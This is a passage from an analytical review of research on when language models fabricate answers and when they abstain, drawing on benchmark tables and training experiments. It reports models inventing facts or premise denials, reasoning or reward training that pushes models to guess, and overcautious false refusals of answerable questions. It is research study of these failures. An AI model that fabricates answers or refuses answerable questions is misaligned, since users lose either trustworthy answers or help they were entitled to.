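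*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the incentive argument and extends it to reward models, the programs that score replies during training. If these score confident, detailed replies higher, they too will encourage a model to make up details. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support, since changing the reward for "I don't know" during training shifted the balance between correct answers and hallucinations.

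The incentive argument explains why a model might have a low threshold for answering, but not why one model is better than another at telling whether a document contains the answer. It also doesn't explain why GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B have such different fabrication rates, unless their developers responded to these incentives differently. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores on common tests, but not how much of any particular model's fabrication comes from training aimed at those scores.

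### What happens when the prompt asks for abstention?

If a model fabricates only because it is too ready to answer, telling it to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer should reduce fabrication, but would probably also increase false refusals. Thakur and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they changed the prompt in DeclineCraft. Setiawan (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, using three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights.

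He took 1,000 questions from two existing reading tests and gave the models five passages with each question. In one condition the passages supported the correct answer, in another they covered a related topic but didn't contain the answer, and in a third he edited a passage to support a wrong answer. For a question about who sang a certain song, the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Only 532 of the questions allowed a clean edit.

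When the answer was missing, most of the models abstained even without instructions about when to do so. On average, the models answered 6% of these questions, mostly because of Phi-4-mini, which answered 26.7% of them on one of the two reading tests. An instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information cut the average to 0.3%. These rates are far below those of many models in Roig's study, but the reply format may have helped. Even without the instruction, every reply had to state whether the model had decided to "answer" or "abstain", which is a strong hint that abstaining is allowed.

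The instruction also reduced the share of questions that the models answered when they had supportive passages, from 91.7% to 79.3%. Setiawan checked 378 replies that had changed from an answer to an abstention. In 54.2% of them the original answer had been wrong, so abstaining was an improvement, but in the other 45.8% the model had given up a correct answer.

With the misleading passage, the instruction reduced the share of questions answered from 58.2% to 41.6%. Setiawan also tried asking the models to reason about the passages before deciding. Two other checks compared the passages with what the models remembered from training. The first made a model abstain if its answer from the passages differed from a confident answer from memory. The second used a separate program to test whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory.

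In the table below, a hit means the model answered a question that came with supportive passages, and a false alarm means it answered one that came with a misleading passage. The values of d′ and c are calculated from Setiawan's averages.

| Method | Answered, supportive | Answered, misleading | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 91.7% | 58.2% | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruction to abstain | 79.3% | 41.6% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
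| Instruction to reason first | 78.5% | 37.8% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Comparison with an answer from memory | 33.4% | 13.3% | 0.7 | +0.8 |
| Test for contradictions with memory | 54.7% | 14.0% | 1.2 | +0.5 |

The methods made the models much more cautious, but none made them noticeably better at telling the two kinds of passage apart. Hits in this calculation include wrong answers, so it avoids the problem with grounding accuracy. Its weaknesses are that it averages over different models and that the misleading condition covers only about half of the questions.

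The misleading passages also test something other than fabrication. If someone changes the rent in Hale's lease from $1,450 to $1,540, a model that reports $1,540 has read the document correctly. Setiawan's prompts told the models to use only the passages, yet he counted any answer based on the altered passage as a failure. Across all five methods, 59.6% of the answers the models gave in this condition repeated the false name or figure from the passage. Another 36.2% were wrong in other ways, and 4.3% were correct despite the passage.

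The comparison with missing answers is more relevant to Roig's claim. Without the instruction, d′ is about 2.9 when the answer is missing, compared with 1.2 when the passage is misleading. The same models can therefore be good at detecting one reason to abstain but poor at another, so a single threshold can't account for all of their behaviour.

### Risk–coverage curves

Signal detection theory estimates a range of possible thresholds from one pair of scores, while a *risk–coverage curve* uses more information. The evaluator ranks a model's answers by confidence, starts with the most confident ones, and gradually adds the rest. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers are included, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

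Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the risk will be about 20% at every level of coverage. If it is less confident in every wrong answer than in any correct one, the risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 80%, then rises to 20% at full coverage. The area under the curve is about 0.20 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so a lower value is better. The model makes the same number of errors in both cases, but a higher confidence threshold would reduce the risk only in the second.

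Setiawan calculated this area from the models' stated confidence scores. It was 0.434 with the instruction to abstain and about 0.45 with each of the two checks. The checks prevented many answers based on misleading passages, but they didn't make confidence a better guide to which answers were right. The area also depends on how many answers are wrong overall, so it doesn't measure how well the models ranked their answers.

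A similar curve could show how much of the difference between GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B comes from readiness to answer. An evaluator could plot the share of answerable questions that Llama answers correctly against its fabrication rate at each confidence threshold. If a higher threshold cut fabrication to about 3% while Llama still correctly answered close to 90% of the answerable questions, then Llama could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions but was too ready to answer. If its correct answers instead fell toward 30%, as the signal-detection estimate predicts, raising the threshold would not make it as reliable as GLM.

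## Do longer documents, more retrieval and more reasoning change both abilities alike?

Testing the same model while changing one condition shows whether both scores change. This is more controlled than comparing two models, which differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show why one fabricates more.

### Longer documents

Roig tested all 35 models on document collections of 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000, leaving out models that weren't built for the longer lengths. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy across all questions fell for 25 of the 26 models, with a median loss of 10.4 points. The fabrication rate rose for 19 models and fell for seven, with a median change of 3.8 points upward.

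Roig's figures suggest that rising fabrication usually accounts for a small part of the loss of accuracy, although he writes that it drives much of the loss. His averages at 32,000 tokens imply that about a third of the questions are unanswerable. If that share is the same at 128,000 tokens, a 3.8-point rise in fabrication lowers overall accuracy by about 1.3 points. Most of the typical loss must then come from answerable questions, especially those that require combining facts from many documents.

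Individual models changed in very different ways. The fabrication rates below are the lowest each model reached at any temperature.

| Model | Overall accuracy, 32K to longest length | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.87% → 82.68% | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 79.38% → 51.53% | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.42% → 57.11% | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
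| GLM 4.6 | 93.26% → 37.65% | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.45% → 72.00% | 3.37% | 12.43% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.11% → 44.15% | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |

GLM 4.6 is the most extreme case. Its fabrication rate rose from 7.04% to 69.53%, and its grounding accuracy fell from 94.84% to 57.94%. Both abilities declined, although Roig presents the result as a widening gap between them. A lower threshold for answering can't explain both changes, because answering more readily doesn't make a model miss facts that it used to find.

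The one-ability formula from earlier predicts that if length makes both kinds of question harder by the same amount, a model's odds of success on unanswerable questions should remain a fixed fraction of its odds on answerable ones. Roig gives grounding accuracy at 200,000 tokens for only two models, and one of them, Qwen3 Coder 480B, fits the prediction closely. Its grounding accuracy fell from 92.86% at the short length to 81.71% at the long one, while its fabrication rate rose from 12.20% to 27.58%, so the fraction changed only from 0.55 to 0.59.

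The formula fits GLM 4.6 less well. Based on the model's fall in grounding accuracy, it predicts a fabrication rate of about 50% at 200,000 tokens, but the actual rate was nearly 70%. Fabrication therefore increased more than the model's reading errors would suggest. The model may have become more prone to answer as well as worse at reading, or it may have lost a separate ability to avoid fabrication faster than its ability to find information.

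Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate instead fell by almost 8 points at 128,000 tokens. Roig says its grounding accuracy also fell substantially but doesn't give the figure. A model that abstains more often on every kind of question would show the same pattern. If Llama's sensitivity (d′) had stayed the same and only its threshold for answering had risen, its grounding accuracy would have dropped from 67% to about 59%. Without knowing its rate of false refusals, we can't count this case as a dissociation.

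Qwen3 4B may be a case where length affected one ability and not the other. Its fabrication rate was almost the same at 200,000 tokens as at 32,000, while its overall accuracy fell by 28 points. But overall accuracy includes questions that combine many documents, where accuracy falls most with length. In addition, between 8% and 13% of its replies at 200,000 tokens, depending on the temperature, ran on until the program cut them off. Its grounding accuracy at that length would show how much of the loss came from failing to find single facts.

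Temperature had small and mixed effects. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases. Higher temperatures gave the best grounding accuracy in 53% of cases and the lowest fabrication rate also in 53%.

### Searching once and searching again

A longer collection gives a model more text, whether or not it is relevant, while a retrieval system is designed to add only relevant text. Retrieval should therefore make it easier for the model both to find an answer and to notice when none exists.

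Thakur and colleagues tested this with DeclineCraft, their Minecraft benchmark. They ran 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking", which gave 40 configurations. Each configuration received 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

A language model wrote the questions. It first read three random passages from the older wiki pages and wrote a short scene about a player, such as someone riding a horse across the plains. The researchers' program then picked a related passage, from the older pages for an answerable question and from the newer ones for an unanswerable question. The language model chose a fact from that passage, wrote a question about it and added the question to the scene. A second model checked that the older pages contained answers to the answerable questions but not to the unanswerable ones. The researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand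 and replaced 21 malformed ones.

The models answered under three conditions. In the first, they had no wiki pages. In the second, they had five passages from a search of the older pages. In the third, each model judged whether those five passages were enough. If it decided they weren't, it wrote up to five follow-up questions to search for more passages. It could do this twice before answering.

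| Average over 40 configurations | No search | One search | Further searches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answer accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |
| Correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

One search improved both abilities. Correct abstention rose significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations, and in 33 the models also attempted more of the answerable questions. If the models had only become more cautious, they would have attempted fewer, so they had become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

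The size of that improvement is harder to interpret. Without passages, the models' accuracy on the "answerable" questions was only 24.3%, so they didn't know the answers to most of those either. The two kinds of question only became really different once the models had passages to read. The prompts also suggested different abstentions, beginning "The provided context does not contain the answer" with passages and "I do not know the answer" without them. Models may be more willing to say that a text lacks the answer than to say that they don't know it.

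Allowing further searches significantly reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and significantly increased it in none. Accuracy barely changed. This result and the benefit of the first search both hold under the lenient scoring rule, which accepts premise denials, but the number of significant changes falls to 22 for further searches and 32 for the first search.

A lower threshold for answering explains nearly all of this apparent dissociation, in which one score fell by 10 points and the other hardly moved. The models already attempted 97.3% of the answerable questions after one search, so greater readiness to answer could raise that figure very little. If every attempt at an answerable question counts as a hit, and every reply to an unanswerable question except a correct abstention counts as a false alarm, d′ falls from about 2.1 after one search to 1.9 after several,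 while the criterion c moves from −0.9 to −1.1. If only the threshold had changed, the models would have attempted 98.5% of the answerable questions after several searches instead of 97.9%, a difference of about four questions in 700.

#### Why more text makes models readier to answer

One question is about the types of "Sulfur Cube", a creature missing from the older pages. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, invented three types when it had no pages. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found a page about a different creature, the Magma Cube, wrote that this was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

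Further searches add text, but they also add follow-up questions and a step in which the model judges the passages. Thakur and colleagues therefore tried fetching ten passages at once instead of five. For the 11 models in this comparison, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with further searches. The extra text may explain part of the fall, but the researchers couldn't separate its effect from those of the other two changes.

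In another experiment, eight models received between one and ten passages. With ten passages instead of one, their average accuracy rose from 54.7% to 72.2%, but correct abstention fell from 58.5% to 49.9%. If more text simply helped or harmed a single ability, both scores would have moved in the same direction. A likely explanation is that a larger set of passages is more likely to contain the answer, but also more likely to contain something that resembles it. In a search through Hale's leases, a tenth passage might supply the missing rent or another tenant's pet deposit.

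The search method had a similar effect. A plain keyword search gave the lowest average accuracy across 12 models, 65.7%, but the highest rate of correct abstention, 59.4%. The most elaborate method combined keyword search with search by meaning, rewrote the question and re-ranked the results. It raised accuracy to 71.4% but lowered correct abstention to 49.8%. These differences are weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because switching a model from the standard search to an alternative made a statistically significant difference in only 3 of 60 comparisons.

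The scene at the start of each question also affects abstention, because it leads the search toward familiar pages. When the researchers removed the scenes, correct abstention rose for all ten models, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average, and the models attempted about the same share of answerable questions. A person who describes their whole situation before asking about a missing clause may therefore be more likely to get an invented answer than one who asks only about the clause.

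Thakur and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also examine what happens when passages fall short. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the retrieved text alone was enough to answer a question and how models behaved when it wasn't. All its questions had answers, so a model with insufficient text could still be right from memory. That is much less likely with DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studied how further retrieval affects abstention, and the step in DeclineCraft where a model judges its own passages is partly based on that study's method.

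### Better answers without better abstention

Larger models answered the Minecraft questions better but did not abstain better. Across the 20 open models, size had a rank correlation of +0.60 with accuracy and −0.24 with correct abstention. The correlation with abstention isn't statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.25. Abstention is therefore unlikely to improve with size as strongly as accuracy does, at least on this test. Ming and colleagues, however, had found that larger models within a single family abstained more reliably.

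Accuracy also predicted abstention poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.28 across the 40 configurations that wasn't significant (p = 0.08). In Roig's data, by contrast, models with higher grounding accuracy clearly tended to fabricate less.

Some models' rankings even reverse between the two tests. GLM 4.5 Air fabricated far less than Llama 3.3 70B in Roig's study. In DeclineCraft, however, Llama 3.3 70B correctly abstained on 73.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 57.7% for GLM 4.5 Air without thinking and 52.8% with it. Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated the least of any model at 200,000 tokens, but its 13.0% on DeclineCraft was the lowest score among models with thinking off or unavailable.

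Scoring explains part of the Qwen3 Next result, since the model belongs to one of the two families that denied premises more often than they abstained. The tests also differ in that DeclineCraft lets models use what they remember. But if fabrication resistance were a single, stable capability, a model's rank should be more consistent across tests than it is here. Noticing that a tenant has no lease may be a different skill from noticing that a familiar game has a new item, or a model's threshold may depend on the subject.

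### More reasoning

Reasoning before replying gives a model more opportunity both to detect that information is missing and to fill the gap with a plausible guess.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some questions lack necessary information, some have false premises, and others have no known answer. A few of the datasets, such as SQuAD 2.0, come with a passage, but most test something broader than reading a document.

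The researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models' rate of correct abstention was 24% lower.

The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, the subjects these models had trained on most. To make unanswerable problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, so a problem that gives a price and a quantity and then asks for the total would keep only the question about the total. The s1.1 model solved more of the complete problems than Qwen 2.5 but abstained on fewer of the incomplete ones, and it sometimes made up the missing numbers.

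Training for reasoning changes a model's weights, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also kept s1.1 unchanged and varied how much it could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised its accuracy, but correct abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. They also changed the reasoning setting on OpenAI's o1, with mixed results.

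Greater readiness to answer could explain the loss of abstentions but probably not much of the gain in accuracy. The models in this study were usually right when they abstained, so they had few wrongly refused questions left to answer correctly. The better accuracy must therefore come mainly from better problem-solving. This result is a dissociation between solving problems and abstaining, although solving a mathematics problem is a different ability from finding information in a document.

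The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt even when the final answer did not. A reasoning model may therefore produce some sign that information is missing and still answer. The researchers suggest that training rewards confident, definite answers, which would lower the threshold for answering without removing whatever produces the doubt. They found some support in Tülu 3, a series of models with a public checkpoint from each training stage. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers.

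#### From "I don't know" to "it doesn't exist"

The models in AbstentionBench are now old. Thakur and colleagues tested newer ones, including 13 whose thinking could be switched on and off without changing the weights. When the models were given no wiki pages, thinking lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points. The drop was significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly.

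With thinking, the models often denied a question's premise instead of admitting they didn't know the answer. Across 3,404 pairs of replies to the same question, thinking changed 372 abstentions to premise denials and only 51 denials to abstentions. Of all the abstentions that thinking changed, 54.6% became denials and the rest became attempted answers.

Under the lenient rule, which counts denials as correct, thinking raised the average score by 1.9 points, with five significant increases and three significant decreases. The two rules give different results because denials increased by about 16 points, replacing the lost abstentions and some attempted answers as well. Thinking made the models less likely to abstain, but not more likely overall to answer as if the item existed. This is therefore weak evidence that reasoning increases fabrication in the sense of inventing a specific answer,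 although some denials also included an invented figure.

When the models had passages from one search, thinking raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average but had no consistent effect on abstention. Correct abstention rose by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount for the other seven, for an average change of −0.9 points.

| Model, thinking off → on | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy | Correct abstention |
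|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.1% → 98.4% | 64.4% → 68.5% | 35.0% → 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7% → 96.4% | 69.5% → 72.0% | 83.3% → 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% → 96.0% | 56.8% → 69.7% | 87.7% → 73.7% |

Qwen3 8B improved at both tasks. If greater caution alone explained its gain in correct abstention, it would have attempted about 95% of answerable questions, but it attempted 98.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly became less cautious, answering far more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. Gemma 4 31B lost correct abstentions mainly because it switched to denials. Thinking turned 58 of its abstentions into denials and only 3 denials into abstentions, while equal numbers changed from abstention to answer and from answer to abstention.

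The same change in conditions therefore improved both scores in one model, shifted the threshold in another and changed how a third refused. None of the three results shows that better reading causes more fabrication.

### Tools that supply the facts

A developer can also reduce fabrication without relying on the model to recognise what it doesn't know. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built software tools for planning how to insert a gene into human DNA. The tools calculate quantities such as how many unintended sites the insertion might affect. If a quantity is outside their scope, they explicitly report it as unknown.

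One study gave three models 40 planning goals, each requiring six quantities that only a tool could provide. With no tools and a simple prompt, the models invented 97.1% to 100% of the 240 quantities. Telling them not to fabricate reduced this to zero for two models and to five quantities for the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the tools, no model fabricated anything.

The two larger models obtained 81% and 84% of the required quantities through the tools, while the smallest obtained only 27%. Ali and colleagues conclude that the tools kept the models from fabricating but didn't make them capable of the work.

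This separates the two outcomes clearly, but it doesn't show that the small model is good at recognising missing information. The researchers designed the tool layer so that every reported quantity has to come from a tool, and a model that fails to call the right one leaves the quantity out. The small model's fabrication rate of zero is mostly a result of that design, and its completion rate of 27% is a better measure of what the model itself can do.

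## Can training change one ability without the other?

Roig suspected that resistance to fabrication comes from training, but he could only compare finished models, which also differ in size, design and data. A training experiment tests one model before and after training, which removes those differences. The best experiments also train a second copy with one part of the training left out, because any training changes several things at once, including the length and form of the replies.

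As with changes to the prompt, a fall in fabrication is a sign of greater skill only if false refusals don't rise to match.

### Training that rewards only answers

In reinforcement finetuning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers use it to improve mathematical reasoning. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this training affects declining to answer in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

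The models trained on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, even though it was instructed to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that this kind of scoring encourages guessing.

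In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The original problem says the numbers start at 1. Without that detail there are many possible answers, but a model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues tabulate accuracy only after training, so their table doesn't show how much accuracy the models gained. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports accuracy before and after training for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training without unanswerable questions raised the model's accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 67.5%. Its refusals of unanswerable questions fell from 9.4% to 4.4%, and its false refusals fell from 18.8% to 0.5%.

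Much of that gain in accuracy came from answering more often. The original model was right on 60% of the answerable questions it attempted, so attempting nearly all of them at that rate would have raised its accuracy to about 60%. Better answers account for the other 8 points. Training both improved the model's problem-solving and lowered its threshold for answering.

A related effect appears when models use software tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues gave models tasks with either no tools or only irrelevant ones. The more they strengthened a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, the more it hallucinated tools.

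### Adding questions that have no answer

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, on which the model earned the point only by refusing. The table shows each model's average results on three unanswerable tests and five answerable ones.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused, standard → with 10% | Accuracy on answerable questions, standard → with 10% |
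|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 83% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6% → 91% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5% → 13% | 49% → 47% |

Three of the models gained at least 75 points in refusals and lost only 2 to 4 points of accuracy. This may not reflect a gain in skill, because false refusals on hard problems don't necessarily lower accuracy. A model that gets half of those problems wrong could refuse that entire half without losing any accuracy.

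The easiest tests are more informative. After the new training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85% on ordinary school word problems, so it refused at most 15% of them. It also refused 85% of the unanswerable ones. At least after this training, it was good at telling the two kinds apart, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.1 or more.

It's harder to say whether training on unanswerable problems taught the model to distinguish them from answerable ones. The copy with standard training answered 92% of the unanswerable word problems. If it had the same d′ of 2.1, it would have refused fewer than one of the 1,320 answerable ones, which looks the same as never refusing. Because it answered almost everything, its replies give little indication of whether it could also make the distinction.

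The training also seemed to carry over to other subjects. On factual questions from SelfAware that have no known answer, such as where all aliens are located, the same model's refusals rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues infer that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. However, they left out SelfAware's answerable questions, and none of their answerable tests covered general facts, so a model that had started refusing every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware.

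Larger shares of unanswerable problems in the training data affected models differently. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changed little at 10%, but at 30% it refused about 90% of the unanswerable questions with no clear loss of accuracy. Some of the other models' losses may come from faulty training data. A language model wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers judged only 87% of a sample to be correct. A faulty version that still has an answer trains the model to refuse a question it should answer.

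These results say more about abstention than about finding information, since a mathematics problem is only a few lines long.

### Changing the cost of a false refusal

Liang and colleagues used a more detailed reward. Their model, Abstain-R1, first learned to imitate 4,600 example replies, then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. It received these points, plus one for using the required format:

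| Question | Reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong account of what is missing | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | 1 |

The penalty for a false refusal determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose that a question has an answer with probability q, that the model would answer it correctly with probability p if so, and that a false refusal costs k points. Answering earns qp points on average. Abstaining earns (1 − q) − kq, provided the model can explain what is missing. Answering is therefore the better choice when

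q > 1/(1 + p + k).

If p is 0.6, a model should answer when q is above 63% if there is no penalty, 48% if the penalty is half a point, and 38% if it is one point. Liang and colleagues trained a version with each penalty. The table shows d′ and the criterion c, calculated from these versions' refusal rates.

| Penalty | Accuracy on answerable questions | False refusals | Unanswerable questions refused | d′ | c |
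|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 1.3 | −0.2 |

Removing the one-point penalty lowered the model's threshold for refusing, so it refused far more questions of both kinds, but it got no better at telling the two kinds apart.

Compared with the original model, however, Abstain-R1 trained with the one-point penalty refuses far more of the unanswerable questions, 68.1% rather than 9.4%. Its false refusals rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and its accuracy improved by 8 points. The original model refused a larger share of the answerable questions than of the unanswerable ones, which gives a d′ of −0.4. On these figures, training greatly improved the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

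But Liang and colleagues also gave the original model five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable. Its refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose to 59.2%, with 23.2% false refusals. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require changing the model's weights. Some of it may have come only from following the required format, since a refusal counted only if the model wrote "I don't know" in a specified way.

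The gain was also much smaller on Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, than on the main test, which draws on the same collections as the 4,600 example replies. On Abstain-QA, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and false refusals from 15.3% to 16.8%, so d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.7.

The version trained without unanswerable questions is a better comparison than the original model, because it shows what those questions added. Its accuracy was 67.5%, ten points higher than Abstain-R1's, and it made almost no false refusals, but it fabricated much more. Abstain-R1 has a higher d′, at 1.3 against 0.9, but the criterion changed more, rising from −2.1 to −0.2. Training on unanswerable questions therefore mostly made the model more cautious, with a smaller gain in skill.

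This reward requires labels showing which questions have answers. Without them, a developer can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model then scores best by answering only when its confidence is above 50%, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose with t set at 0.5.

### Training on documents

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) presents Trust-Align, a method that trains models to refuse when the supplied documents don't support an answer. Leaving the refusal examples out of the training data lowered Llama 3 8B's overall score by 10.2%. Because that score averages the quality of answers, refusals and citations, the drop alone doesn't show whether the examples made the model more skilled or more cautious. With the full training, the same model slightly outscored GPT-4 on one test, 54.85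 to 54.69, while answering only 16% of the questions. Whether it refused too often depends on how many of the questions the documents answered.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the German AI company Aleph Alpha that creates missing answers during training by hiding parts of each document. The method therefore doesn't need any unanswerable questions. A program hides one sentence at a time and records how this changes the model's probabilities for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. It then makes two versions of the document, each with 60% of the text hidden. The "Merlin" version keeps the text that best supports the correct answer, while the "Morgana" version keeps the text most likely to produce a wrong one. For a question about the rent in Hale's lease, the Merlin version would keep the rent, and the Morgana version might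 hide it and keep the security deposit.

The model, called Arthur, trains on the original document and both altered versions, all unlabeled. It has to answer correctly on the Merlin version, but it can either answer correctly or refuse on the Morgana version, because enough evidence sometimes remains. Refusing whenever text is hidden wouldn't work, since both versions hide the same amount.

Deiseroth and colleagues compared this with standard training on the same questions. The clearest results are from HotpotQA, a reading test whose questions are all answerable and require combining facts from different passages. The last two columns include only questions that the model answered correctly from the full text.

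| Model and training | Accuracy, full text | Wrong answers, Morgana version | Correct answers, Merlin version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, before | 51% | 65% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, standard | 80% | 74% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Merlin-Arthur | 83% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 61% | 49% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, standard | 84% | 72% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Merlin-Arthur | 86% | 8% | 94% |
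| Qwen3 4B, before | 44% | 61% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B, standard | 84% | 76% | 99% |
| Qwen3 4B, Merlin-Arthur | 86% | 8% | 93% |

Both kinds of training raised accuracy by about the same amount, but standard training made wrong answers on the Morgana version more common, while Merlin-Arthur training made them rare. A higher threshold for answering can't explain most of this difference. Based on their d′, if the models with standard training had become cautious enough to give equally few wrong answers, they would have answered only about 60% of the questions correctly on the Merlin version. The models with Merlin-Arthur training answered 90% to 94% correctly.

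This is the best evidence so far that training can reduce fabrication without a large rise in false refusals, and it concerns documents. But the test hides text in the same way as the training did, so it doesn't show how the models would handle a lease that never had a pet clause. Accuracy may also have risen partly because training taught the models to give shorter replies, which are more likely to meet the test's requirement of an exact match.

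Parametric knowledge also complicates the results. Before Merlin-Arthur training, hiding nearly all of the text in the Morgana version made the correct answer more likely again, because the models relied on parametric knowledge instead. After training, this no longer happened. Part of what the models learned may therefore be to ignore parametric knowledge rather than to notice gaps in a document.

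Merlin-Arthur training doesn't help on every dataset. On TriviaQA, which does include unanswerable questions, standard training raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 37% to 62%, while its rate of wrong answers on the Morgana version barely changed, from 9% to 8%. Merlin-Arthur training reached the same accuracy but with 15% wrong answers on the Morgana version. Standard training on TriviaQA thus improved answering with little change in fabrication, whereas the choice of training on HotpotQA mainly affected fabrication rather than accuracy.

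#### The company's later results

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later company article with the same title as the paper, Parcalabescu reports results from five reading tests. Wrong answers on texts with insufficient evidence fell by up to 35 percentage points compared with the original models, and by 18 to 20 points compared with standard training. The article also uses stricter scoring, which no longer counts a correct answer as a success when the text doesn't support it, because the model may have remembered the answer.

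Parcalabescu co-wrote the paper, so this is a company reporting on its own method. She also describes a test on material unlike the training data, the case files for a German hydrogen pipeline. The test has 100 questions about whether the project meets a legal condition, and the files don't settle 22 of them. An internal Aleph Alpha model with Merlin-Arthur training recognised that 20 of those 22 couldn't be settled from the files, compared with 11 for the same model with standard training. Of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, three, including Claude Opus 4.8, recognised 16 each, and the newer Claude Opus 5 recognised only 6.

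That caution also led to false refusals. The article reports that the Merlin-Arthur model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15, yet Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy. Opus 4.8 can't have been right on more than 85 questions, so the Merlin-Arthur model, which was less accurate, must have wrongly abstained on at least ten of the 78 that the file settled. Without the number of false refusals under standard training, the legal test can't show how much of the improvement was skill. Parcalabescu acknowledges that giving the Morgana version more weight during training makes a model more cautious and could lead it to abstain on questions it could have answered.

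### Before and after

The next table collects the results that have comparable figures. In the Shi rows, the first column of scores is for answerable school word problems and the second is for unanswerable ones. The Deiseroth rows are for Qwen3 4B on HotpotQA and use the Morgana version for unanswerable questions. Their last column gives all failures on the Merlin version, including wrong answers and refusals.

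| Training | Subject | Correct on answerable questions | Answered when unanswerable | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, before → standard | Mathematics | Only given after training, 90% | 70% → 92% | Not reported |
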